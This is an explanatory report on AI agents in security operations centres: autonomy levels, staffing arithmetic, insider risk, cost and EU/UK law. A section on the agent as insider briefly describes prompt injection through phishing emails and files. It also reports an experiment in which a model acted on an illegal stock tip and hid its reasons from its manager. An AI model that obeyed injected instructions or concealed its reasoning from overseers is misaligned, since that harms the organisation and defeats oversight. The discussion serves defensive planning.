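# How few people can AI-assisted security decisions involve and still be properly overseen?

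## What security decisions are and who takes part in them

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Most of its work starts with an alert, a notice from monitoring software that something on the network looks wrong. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, but each one still requires security decisions. Somebody has to choose whether to investigate or dismiss it and, if the threat is real, whether to block an address, isolate a machine, patch a flaw or tell outsiders what happened.

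People used to make most security decisions, with scripts handling the routine cases. AI agents, which use tools and carry out several steps without instructions for each one, now prepare many of these decisions and make some themselves. According to Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, 79% of security operations centers (SOCs) use AI tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. How many people a SOC can remove from its decisions depends on what those people were doing, which is easiest to see by following one alert.

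### One alert, from detection to recovery

QNET is a direct-selling company with a small security operations center (SOC). An employee there opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to fetch more code from the attacker's server. Microsoft, whose Defender software protects QNET's machines, published a timeline of the attack. At 09:23:20, two separate detection engines flagged the activity.

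Nobody at QNET made a decision at that moment. In detection, people decide earlier, when they choose which patterns of activity should raise an alert. Senior analysts usually make that choice, and AI has begun to take over part of the work. *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, by two Google Cloud executives (Ramsey and Chakravarty, 2026), describes an agent, still in preview, that writes new detection rules and tests them on synthetic events.

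The next step is triage, which means sorting alerts into those that need action and those the SOC can close. SOCs commonly rank their analysts in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Tier 1 does the triage, Tier 2 investigates, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden attackers and does the forensic work. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident-response guide from the US standards institute NIST, recommends that the first reviewer check that an incident has happened and then estimate its severity and urgency.

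An agent can now do all of that. Google's triage agent, which is on general release, gathers its own evidence and returns a verdict with an explanation. Ramsey and Chakravarty report that it has handled over 5 million alerts and takes 60 seconds to do what typically takes an analyst 30 minutes. Its verdict can be a decision or only advice, depending on how the customer uses it. In a survey by another vendor, Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, 57% of AI users had a person review every verdict before closing the alert, while 40% had senior analysts spot-check a sample. Closing an alert is itself a security decision, because a mistaken closure leaves an attacker inside with nobody looking.

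Investigation establishes what happened and which machines and accounts were affected. Much of the work is looking up and copying information. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14 months inside a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as Tier 1 analysts. At that SOC, the same person triages an alert and gathers the evidence. For a typical alert, the analyst checked whether an outside address had a bad reputation, searched the logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, matched that machine's network address to a device, and matched the device to its owner. Each lookup used a different system and needed the result of the one before.

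The researchers built an agent to run this chain and draft the report. It could read the SOC's systems but not change them, so a bad run only wasted an investigation. The analyst read the draft, decided what to do, and closed the ticket under their own name. On 34 of the 108 tickets the team analysed, the analyst struck out the action the agent had recommended, but often kept most of the agent's evidence.

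Containment is an action that stops an attack from spreading, such as isolating a machine or disabling an account. A Tier 2 analyst often orders it, but not always alone. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leadership may make the decision when the response is drastic, such as shutting down a critical service, and that the owner of the affected system may know best what to protect first. Lawyers take part if the case may go to court, and human resources if the suspect is an employee. The guide also recommends a written policy on which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, so that staff know this before an attack.

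At QNET none of these people took part. By 09:25:02 the software had correlated the alerts and selected isolation. It started isolating the machine 14 seconds later and had finished by 09:25:28, 128 seconds after the first detection. The analyst who picked up the case found the machine already isolated and a log of what had happened to it. Microsoft says the verdicts that trigger isolation have 99% precision, so about one in a hundred would be wrong.

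A person did make a decision behind this, but it was earlier and more general. An administrator chooses, for each group of devices, whether remediation runs automatically or waits for approval, and can exclude a group from Microsoft's automated containment. The isolation is temporary, and the customer's security staff can lift it at any time. Google is more cautious. Its containment tool is in preview, and it leaves high-impact actions to analysts.

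Recovery puts the affected systems back into service. Somebody has to judge when that is safe and weigh the disruption that the repair will cause. QNET's analysts began their work at this stage, finding the root cause and deciding when to reconnect the machine. Decisions about disclosure often fall in the same period, and Nelson and colleagues want designated people to contact regulators and the police, with management's approval. AI use is least documented at this step. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design for a future SOC in which agents restore systems and write the incident reports while people supervise.

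### How far the AI may act alone

The university's agent and QNET's software are both "AI in the SOC", but one could only read and the other cut a machine off the network. A scale of autonomy levels describes this difference, and the one in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) runs from L0 to L4.

| Level | What the AI does | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Supplies information at most | Do the work | An analyst reads raw logs and blocks an address by hand |
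| L1, advisory | Proposes | Decide and act | Software scores alerts by severity; an analyst resets the password |
| L2, approved | Prepares the action, then waits | Approve or refuse each action | Software lines up the isolation of a critical server; an analyst confirms |
| L3, bounded | Acts within fixed limits | Watch, stop it if necessary, check a sample afterwards | Software blocks an address, and the block expires by itself |
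| L4, full | Acts | Hear about it afterwards or not at all | Software merges duplicate alerts and ranks the rest |

The most important distinction is between L2 and L3. At L2 a person is *in the loop*, which means the action does not happen until that person approves it. At L3 a person is *on the loop*, which means they supervise the system, can stop it, and check its work afterwards. An action envelope replaces the approval at L3. It is the set of actions the AI may take without asking, within limits that an accountable person has fixed in advance. QNET's isolation was an L3 action. Ghanem argues that most disputes about "human oversight" are about which of these two arrangements people have in mind.

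The vocabulary is not settled. Mohsin and colleagues use the same five level numbers with much the same meanings, but they count both Level 2 and Level 3 as "on the loop". Anyone promised "a human on the loop" by a vendor should therefore ask whether the system waits for that human before acting.

An autonomy level applies to a kind of action, not to a whole SOC. The same team can sensibly let software rank alerts at L4, isolate office laptops at L3 and act on a critical server only at L2, depending mostly on how bad a mistake would be and how easily the team could undo it. This makes surveys that ask for one overall answer hard to interpret. Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, another vendor's survey, asked security professionals for such an answer and found that 14% let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% let it act with human approval, 13% let it only recommend, and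 2% gave it no role. The figures suggest that most organisations see themselves at L2, but they don't show how many of the 70% also have some action running at L3 that respondents didn't think of when answering.

### Operators, supervisors and owners

The human role in these arrangements is usually split among several people with different jobs. Ghanem separates three roles. The *operator* performs or approves single actions, so this role exists only from L0 to L2. The *supervisor* watches the system as a whole, can veto an action or halt everything, and checks samples of past work. Supervisors need to see across many cases more than they need to know any one in depth. The *accountable owner* decides which actions may run at L3 or L4, sets the limits, accepts the remaining risk, and answers for the outcome at every level, including L4, where no other role is engaged. Ghanem also wants the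 owner to be outside the team that builds or runs the models.

Moving an action from L2 to L3 therefore removes the operator and increases reliance on the other two. If an organisation does this without naming a supervisor, the action is in practice at L4, even if the organisation documents it as L3.

Having somebody in each role is not enough either. Oversight is meaningful when the people doing it have the knowledge, information, time and authority to change the outcome. An analyst with an "approve" button and ten seconds per case has the authority and lacks the time. A night-shift supervisor who can see that the software is isolating the wrong machines, but has to ring a director before stopping it, has the opposite problem. On operators who lack the competence, information or time for the task, Ghanem is blunt: such a person "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". (What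 the law demands under the name of oversight is a separate matter.)

### A hospital group with too few hours

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group's SOC has 12 analysts and receives 1,200 alerts a day, and its AI proposes 240 containment actions a day. These figures are not excessive, as *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) estimates that enterprises receive more than 3,000 alerts a day.

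Suppose an analyst needs 10 minutes to deal with an alert by hand. The university's analysts told Banstola and colleagues that a usual ticket took about 8 to 20 minutes, so this is towards the quick end. At that rate, 1,200 alerts a day take 200 hours. Twelve analysts who each work five eight-hour days supply 480 hours a week, or about 69 hours a day when spread over all seven days, because attacks continue at weekends.

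So the invented group has roughly a third of the hours it needs. Handling every alert by hand would take 35 analysts, without allowing for holidays or illness. If the 12 analysts reviewed every alert, they would have just under three and a half minutes for each and no time for other work. The 69 hours also amount to fewer than three analysts on duty at any time, while a new containment proposal arrives every six minutes on average, day and night.

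The group will have to involve fewer people in at least some of its decisions. "Fewer people" can refer to three different numbers: how many people approve a particular decision, how many are entitled to approve decisions of that kind, and how many know of the decision. Suppose that two people must approve isolating the server that stores the group's X-ray images, that eight members of staff are entitled to approve it, and that 20 people can read the incident record. The table shows three separate changes from that starting point, and all of its figures are invented.

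| Arrangement | Approve this decision | Entitled to approve | Know of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| One approval is enough | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Four staff lose the right to approve | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Ten staff lose access to the record | 2 | 8 | 10 |

Each number falls while the other two stay the same. In the third row, the four people who can no longer approve still read about every isolation. In the last row, the ten who lose access never had a vote, so approvals work as before. There can be good reason to restrict access without making the other changes, because incident records can contain details of exploited weaknesses and the names of staff under suspicion. Nelson and colleagues recommend that only authorised personnel see these records.

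Automation mainly changes how many people approve a decision. If the group let its AI isolate office laptops at L3, nobody would approve each isolation, but 20 people might still read the record of it. A manager who wants fewer leaks should therefore reduce the number of people who can read the record, which buying an autonomous agent doesn't do.

The hospital group does not have enough staff hours to involve a competent person in every decision, so it has to let software make some of them alone. The software will sometimes be wrong, so the group still needs people who can notice its mistakes, correct them, answer for them and switch the system off.

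## State why fewer people should be involved, and what each person contributes

The hospital group's most obvious reason to take people out of some decisions is that its staff don't have enough hours. Organisations have three other reasons: attackers move quickly, anyone with access can leak information or make a mistake, and analysts cost money. It helps to consider the four separately, because a change that addresses one often does nothing for the others.

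### Speed

The first machine an intruder gets into is rarely the one they want, so they move on to others. The security industry calls the time between the first access and the first such move the *breakout time*. Before breakout, defenders may be able to contain the intrusion by isolating a single laptop. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company that tracks intrusions at its customers, reported that criminal groups' breakout time averaged 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 in 2024, and that the fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

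Even the average leaves less time than it seems to, because it is measured from when the intruder gets in, not from when an alert appears. Suppose, using invented figures, that an alert at the hospital group appears after 5 minutes, waits 8 minutes in the queue, takes an analyst 10 minutes to investigate, and then waits another 10 for a second person to approve the isolation. That takes 33 minutes in total, by which time the average intruder has already moved. Without the second approval, it takes 23.

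Attackers who steal an online account may not need to break out. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that tricks employees over the phone into giving up their logins. The group has stolen data less than five minutes after taking over an account. A person probably could not approve containment in time to stop that.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand their access to a second group, which does the damage. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It fell because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which leaves little to hand over. The figure does not measure how quickly attackers move through a network. The pattern also appeared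 in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher sensibly recommends treating a routine malware alert as a sign that something worse may follow shortly.

Many attackers are in no hurry. The median time that intruders spent inside before anyone detected them rose from 11 days to 14, and Kutscher puts it at 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. Removing an approval saves minutes, which doesn't help find an intruder who has gone unnoticed for four months. That takes analysts with time to look. Speed is therefore a good reason to require fewer approvals before urgent containment, but not to shrink the team or stop checking the isolations afterwards.

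### Volume

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alerts at a real SOC rather than asking analysts how busy they felt. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that the SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were correct detections of activity that had a legitimate business reason. If the invented hospital group's 1,200 daily alerts had the same mix, its analysts would see one from a true attack about every eight days.

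Better detection software would help less than one might expect because attacks are so rare. On a network with a million events a day, ten of them malicious, a detector that judges 99% of events correctly would flag all or nearly all of the malicious events, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Each alert would then have roughly a one in a thousand chance of being an attack. Ndichu and colleagues regard this base-rate problem as a primary cause of alert fatigue.

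One definition of alert fatigue uses three quantities: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly call malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue sets in when any of these exceeds what the SOC can tolerate. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, or trusting the software's score, any of which can let an attacker go unnoticed.

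The evidence that accuracy falls during a shift is fairly weak because it rests largely on analysts' accounts of their own work. Laboratory evidence is indirect. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) recounts a study by Dutt and colleagues, who trained one group on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real. On a later test, the 52% group found more of the attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Practice on mostly false alarms seems to make people worse at judging them, although even the 12% group saw a far higher share of real attacks than Yang and colleagues found in practice.

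Nobody has a reliable figure for what share of alerts SOCs ignore. Prophet Security, a vendor, surveyed 250 professionals and found that 28% of alerts were ignored on average. Of those respondents, 60% said an ignored alert had later become a serious incident (Expert Insights, *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, 2026). Another vendor, Vectra AI, surveyed 1,450 professionals and found that 63% of alerts were ignored (Techzine, *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise*). These figures are so far apart that the surveys may well have counted different things.

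Some practitioners don't think alert volume is the main problem. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which SOC staff complained more about management's priorities than about false alarms. When the SANS Institute (2026) surveyed security leaders, 24% named poor visibility across the organisation as their biggest barrier, ahead of staffing. Software that closes individual alerts faster won't help much if a team's main problem is that it can't connect them.

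Where volume is the problem, organizations should reduce the number of cases that reach a person. The hospital group's 69 analyst hours a day would cover 414 alerts at 10 minutes each, if the analysts did nothing else. Software would have to close the other 786, about two-thirds of the total, without an analyst. Having one analyst instead of two glance at every alert would also save some hours, but each alert would still get only a hurried glance.

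### Exposure

Security staff see things that criminals will pay for, and an insider can do damage just by having access to view them. In 2025 CrowdStrike dismissed an insider who had shared pictures of his computer screen with outsiders. Hackers posted the pictures, which showed internal dashboards, as proof that they had breached the company. Arghire, in *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*, quotes the company's statement that its systems "were never compromised". The hackers claimed to have paid $25,000, and it is unclear whether the insider was an employee or a contractor.

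Angelo Martino did far more. He worked for a firm that represents victims in negotiations with ransomware gangs, criminals who lock up an organisation's data and demand payment. The BlackCat gang paid him to pass on five clients' negotiating positions, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. Those clients paid $75.25 million in ransoms, according to American Banker's *Ransomware victims got played by their own negotiators*. Martino also attacked other victims with a co-worker and a man from a separate incident-response firm. Martino got 70 months in prison and the other two got 48 each.

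Seniority does not guarantee that someone is trustworthy. Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, stole eight components of hacking tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. His employer lost $35 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

There may be two more cases, though neither suspect had stood trial when the reports appeared. Dutch police arrested the technology chief of an Amsterdam security firm on suspicion of working with the extortion group ShinyHunters, according to Claims Journal's *Cyber Worker Allegedly Moonlighted as ShinyHunters Hacker* (2026). The FBI then arrested an executive at a Canadian ransomware-negotiation firm in the same investigation, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Arrests Executive at Ransomware Negotiation Firm* (2026).

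Most insider incidents are more ordinary than this. Forrester's *Insider Incidents Can Happen To Anyone* attributes 22% of data breaches to internal incidents, slightly under half of them malicious. The rest presumably came from carelessness and mistakes.

The more people have access, the more likely it is that at least one of them will leak, take a bribe, give in to a threat or make a serious mistake. Let *p* be the chance that one person does any of these within a year. If *n* people behave independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The values of *p* below are illustrative.

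| People with access | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |

Nobody knows which column describes a real SOC. Martin and Mercer (2025) point out in *I'm Sorry Dave* that much of personnel security has only a limited basis in evidence. Researchers can study only the insiders who get caught. *p* also doesn't stay fixed. Most known insiders turned after they joined, so a clean background check is little guide to how someone will behave in their fifth year, and a briber will pick the person with the best access and the worst debts.

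The formula is useful even without a good estimate of *p*. As long as the total risk is small, halving the number of people with access roughly halves the risk. If the hospital group cut the readers of its incident records from 20 to 10, it could expect the risk in either of the first two columns to fall by about half.

Independence is the less plausible assumption. Martino's co-worker joined him in the attacks, and people who work together can recruit each other. When bad behaviour clusters like this, the formula overstates the chance that an organisation has at least one insider and understates the chance that it has two at once. The second error matters for any rule that requires two people to approve an action.

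To reduce the risk of insider leaks, fewer people should have access to sensitive information. Requiring fewer approvals would not have affected the CrowdStrike leak or the leak of the negotiating positions, because in both cases the insider only had to read something and pass it on.

### Cost

The financial case for removing people is weaker than it looks. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of a SOC that adopts a large language model (LLM). They compared the analyst hours saved with the price of the LLM, the infrastructure, and the time analysts spend checking its output and redoing what it got wrong. They ran the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and most arrangements lost money. The profitable ones used a very accurate LLM through a provider's service, with low set-up costs and little uncertainty about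 performance. Running an LLM on the SOC's own hardware cost more than it saved at typical alert volumes.

Most of the savings come from not having people check the AI's work. With the most accurate models and low uncertainty, a SOC could afford to spend about 10% of its baseline operating costs on setting up the system. That rose to between 80% and 90% if the model worked with full autonomy, but only to 20% if the cost of redoing bad work was removed. A finance director therefore has a reason to cut the checks that find the AI's mistakes.

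Casoria and colleagues also assume that the finished work is as good as it was before, so they leave out the cost of an attack that a person would have caught and the AI missed. That cost should be included. Ndichu and colleagues cite a 2024 IBM estimate that the average breach costs $4.88 million. If an analyst costs $100,000 a year (an invented figure), that would pay all 12 of the hospital group's analysts for about four years.

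Many SOCs have few people to cut. Crowley (2025), in *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, found that the most common size was 2 to 10 people and that 79% of SOCs ran around the clock. Keeping one seat occupied day and night takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, so a team of ten has about two on duty at a time. An organisation that wants to save money should count the hours its analysts spend on each kind of case, including the checking, before deciding how many analysts it needs.

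### What a person supplies

People are useful in a security decision for several reasons, and some of those reasons need more people than others.

The first is that people and software tend to make different mistakes. The university's analysts rejected nearly a third of their agent's recommendations, so they were plainly not just repeating its judgement, though they may not have been right every time. A second check is useful only if it fails on different cases from the first, and a reviewer who relies on the AI's draft gradually loses that advantage. The 25 SOC practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed anticipated this, and described their worry as shifting from false alarms to missed attacks as people delegate more and look less. Wrongly closed alerts are harder to catch than false alarms because they attract no attention.

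People also know the place they work in. Nearly half of the alerts in the measured SOC were correct detections of legitimate activity, and telling these apart from attacks often depends on facts that no detection rule contains. A hospital analyst might know, for example, that a scanner sends large files abroad every Sunday night because its manufacturer maintains it remotely. In a simulated triage task, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez found that knowledge of the specific network improved decisions more than general expertise did. The practitioners in Thurner and colleagues' study said that language models lack this kind of knowledge, but they blamed their own SOCs' lack of readiness more than the models. Some of this advantage will therefore shrink as SOCs write down what their analysts know, but someone will still have to notice when those facts change, such as when the scanner's schedule moves.

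A person can also be held responsible for a decision. A judge could send Martino to prison, and the authorities could seize his fishing boat, but neither penalty works on an AI agent. Someone who will have to explain a decision later has a reason to look properly before making it. One person is enough for this, and adding more can make the checking worse, because each may assume that another one checked.

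Finally, a person can refuse to do something wrong, or report it. A SOC can use its security tools to read an employee's mail or lock them out of their account. Suppose the hospital group's director wants to know which nurse talked to a journalist about patient safety. With a human team, the director has to ask an analyst to search the mail, and the analyst can say no or tell the board. If the search takes three people, any of them can stop it or expose it. If an AI agent simply follows the director's instructions, no analyst has the chance to refuse or report the search. An organisation can lose this check without deciding to, because nobody designed it as a safeguard.

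There is little evidence of how much this restrains people in practice, and the insider cases are not encouraging. Martino's co-worker could have reported him but joined in instead. Williams kept going for three years. These cases show that the restraint can fail, but they are little help in estimating how often it works, because a scheme that collapses when the first colleague refuses is much less likely to end up in court.

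Logs and audits can replace much of the deterrent that comes from involving more people, but they can't replace a person who can refuse. If every instruction to the agent goes into a log that the director cannot edit, and an outside auditor reads the log, the director will expect to be found out. CrowdStrike, for example, identified its insider through an internal investigation, with no public sign that a colleague had to refuse him anything. But an audit happens after the director already has the nurse's name. The auditor may also see only a routine mail search with a plausible reason attached, while an analyst on the ward's network would know who the nurse was and what she had complained about. Developers could train the agent to refuse such requests, but that offers little protection if the director can change its instructions or buy a different agent. It therefore makes sense to keep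 a person in decisions where the harm is immediate and nobody can undo it.

### The AI agent as an insider

Replacing people with AI in security decisions introduces a system that could itself become an insider threat. Martin and Mercer define a human insider as someone whom an organisation trusts with access and who then abuses that trust in a way that could do damage. They note that the definition also covers AI if it refers to entities instead of people. Several of the characteristics they use to compare human insiders also apply to AI, including how much access the insider has and how far an outsider directs it.

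An attacker can subvert an agent without bribing it, by hiding instructions in text that it reads, a technique called prompt injection. CrowdStrike reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into AI tools at more than 90 organisations in 2025. A SOC agent is exposed to this because much of its job is reading material that attackers wrote, such as phishing emails and malicious files. An agent may also misbehave without an attacker's involvement. Martin and Mercer describe an experiment in which a model acted on an illegal stock tip and hid its reasons from its manager. They caution that this needn't mean the model intended to deceive anyone in the way a person would, though the distinction won't matter much to the people who have to deal with the consequences.

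The exposure formula also applies when an agent replaces people. Suppose the hospital group replaces 10 of the 20 people who can read its incident records with one agent that can read all of them. With *p* at 1%, the change reduces the chance of a leak only if the agent's chance of leaking is below 9.6% a year, the combined chance for the ten people it replaced. (All of these figures are invented.) This comparison doesn't account for the size of a leak. An analyst usually remembers a few cases, while an agent with wide access may expose everything at once, and the same hidden instruction may work on every copy of it.

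One way to limit this is to give the agent read-only access, as the university did. An attacker who took over the agent might then learn a lot but could not use it to shut down a server. Anyone who can change an agent's instructions can potentially reach whatever it can reach, so when the hospital group counts the people who have access, it should include its AI administrators and any vendor staff with the same power.

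## Find the minimum of human involvement that the law sets

The law can require an organisation to keep a person involved in a security decision even when there are good reasons to automate it. The EU has no general rule that a person must approve each containment action, so the duty there is narrower than the phrase "human oversight" suggests. The strict rules mostly protect individuals, for example when a system recognises someone's face or locks an employee out of an account. Otherwise, the law mainly requires competent people to be in charge of the system and managers to answer for it.

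### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, sets its heaviest duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. It splits those duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. If the invented hospital group is in the EU and buys a SOC agent, the vendor is the provider and the group is the deployer.

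Article 14 is mainly about design. Its current text (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong), override the output, and stop the system safely. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and where it operates.

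That list does not include approving each action, so a supervisor who watches an L3 system, can reverse what it did and can halt it might satisfy Article 14 without any operator. L4 would be much harder to defend, because nobody oversees the system while it works.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list doesn't include time, although an overseer with ten seconds per case would hardly have the necessary support. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell staff before using a high-risk system on them at work. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

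Neither article sets a general minimum number of overseers. One might be enough in theory, but the hospital group's AI also runs at night and at weekends, when that person is off duty. The Act doesn't require anyone to sit at a screen the whole time. A supervisor on call at home might be enough, if they can understand the problem and stop the system before it does much harm.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera that compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work, but a hospital can't use that waiver for its own security.

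The recital behind this rule allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator, as the extract from the law firm Mishcon de Reya shows. The hospital group would therefore need one extra person for each match, not an outside panel. The Act doesn't specify how separate the two checks must be, including whether the second person may see the first one's answer. The rule doesn't cover a nurse who unlocks a workstation with her face, because that only confirms she is who she claims to be.

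### Which security tools are high-risk

Most SOC tools probably fall outside the high-risk category. One way a tool can qualify is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. For critical infrastructure, the annex covers AI that serves as a safety component in any of six settings. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, lists these settings, which do not include hospitals: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

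Recital 55 narrows the category further. As quoted by Mishcon de Reya, it states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not itself create duties or exemptions. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a set of draft examples, applies the idea to AI that looks for intruders on a power grid's communication networks, placing such AI outside the high-risk category.

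The tool in that example only alerts staff, and it runs independently of the systems that control the grid. An agent that can disconnect a control computer is a harder case, because a mistaken disconnection could cut off the power. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, defines a safety component to include any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, even if protecting them is not its purpose. A power company therefore shouldn't assume that an L3 containment agent is exempt just because the vendor sells it as a security product.

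For the hospital group, the uncertainty is whether AI counts as a safety component of a regulated product, which can also make it high-risk. Such products include some medical devices. A SOC agent that watches the hospital's network from outside is unlikely to be part of a device. AI that a manufacturer builds into an infusion pump to block intruders might be a safety component, and it is unclear whether the reasoning in Recital 55, which concerns infrastructure, would exempt it.

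SOCs are most likely to overlook the employment section of Annex III. It includes AI that employers use to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, as quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Some security products do something similar when they give every employee a risk score to help find insider threats.

The European Commission's *Employment* gives draft examples of AI systems that are high-risk and systems that are not. A tutoring platform's AI is high-risk because it suspends tutors' accounts for a month when their performance scores stay low, which stops them working. A courier company's parcel tracker is not high-risk, because it monitors workers only incidentally. None of the examples concerns security monitoring. Software that locks an account after a login with a stolen password looks more like the parcel tracker, while software that rates how likely nurses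 are to leak information and sends the ratings to human resources looks more like the tutoring platform. Many products could do both, so the hospital group should decide how it will use the scores before it turns them on.

Adding a person to the process does not change whether a system is high-risk, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human involvement can't alter, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A provider can claim an exemption for a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but the law firm Faegre Drinker notes that systems that profile people can't use it. Splitting the work between agents doesn't change the classification either. If one agent scores employees and another suspends their accounts, the Commission would judge the two as one system. The guidelines are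 not strictly binding, but Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, expect them to influence regulators.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council said this was because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

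Systems already on the market have longer to comply. A vendor that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model under the old rules until it makes a significant change to the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and a public hospital would have to check whether it counts as a public authority. The grace period suits a machine that stays the same for years better than a SOC agent, because a vendor may replace the agent's language model several times a year and it is unclear which of those updates would count as a significant change.

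Providers and deployers of AI systems, high-risk or not, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the ability to use AI with an understanding of it. The Omnibus softened this duty, so an employer no longer has to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital group that does the minimum under this rule could still have supervisors who don't know when to distrust the system.

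### When an account suspension needs a person

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to some ordinary SOC work. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition with exceptions, so it applies even if the person has not complained.

Disabling an employee's account can be a decision about a person, while isolating a server normally is not. Suppose the hospital group's AI detects a nurse's account logging in from abroad at 2 a.m. and disables it. The decision is fully automated because nobody approved it. Whether the law covers it then depends on what happens to the nurse.

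If the helpdesk confirms a locked-out worker's identity and restores her account within 20 minutes, the effect is probably too small for Article 22 to apply. If she can't open patient records, misses three shifts and loses the pay, it probably does apply. Guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators endorsed in 2018 list the relevant factors as how strongly a decision affects someone's circumstances, how long the effect lasts and whether it excludes them from something, but they don't set a limit in hours. The sensible design is a short automatic lock, after which a person decides whether the suspension continues.

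Article 22 allows an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. An employer can't count on any of these exceptions. Consent is weak because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. An employer that relies on the contract has to show that the automated decision is necessary, not just convenient. Under the GDPR's recitals, a law may authorise automated decisions to protect the security of a service, but the hospital group would still need to find such a law in its own country. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the nurse can insist that a person looks at the decision, give her side and contest the outcome.

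Moving the suspension to L2 may not take it outside Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The hospital group might be in a similar position if an analyst approves whatever suspension the software proposes. But SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, and it isn't settled how far the ruling applies when one organisation both produces the score and acts on it.

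In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The test must weigh factors including how far the decision results from profiling. The Act sets no minimum review time or number of reviewers, but ministers can add detail by regulation. It permits more automation than EU law does. An employer can generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person and lets them object, contest the decision and obtain human intervention, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. A UK hospital could therefore let software suspend the nurse's account and offer human intervention afterwards, as long as the person who intervenes can actually reverse the suspension.

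### What makes the involvement meaningful

The EU regulators' 2018 guidelines require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is more detailed. It comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions and offers the document as practical advice, not legal interpretation.

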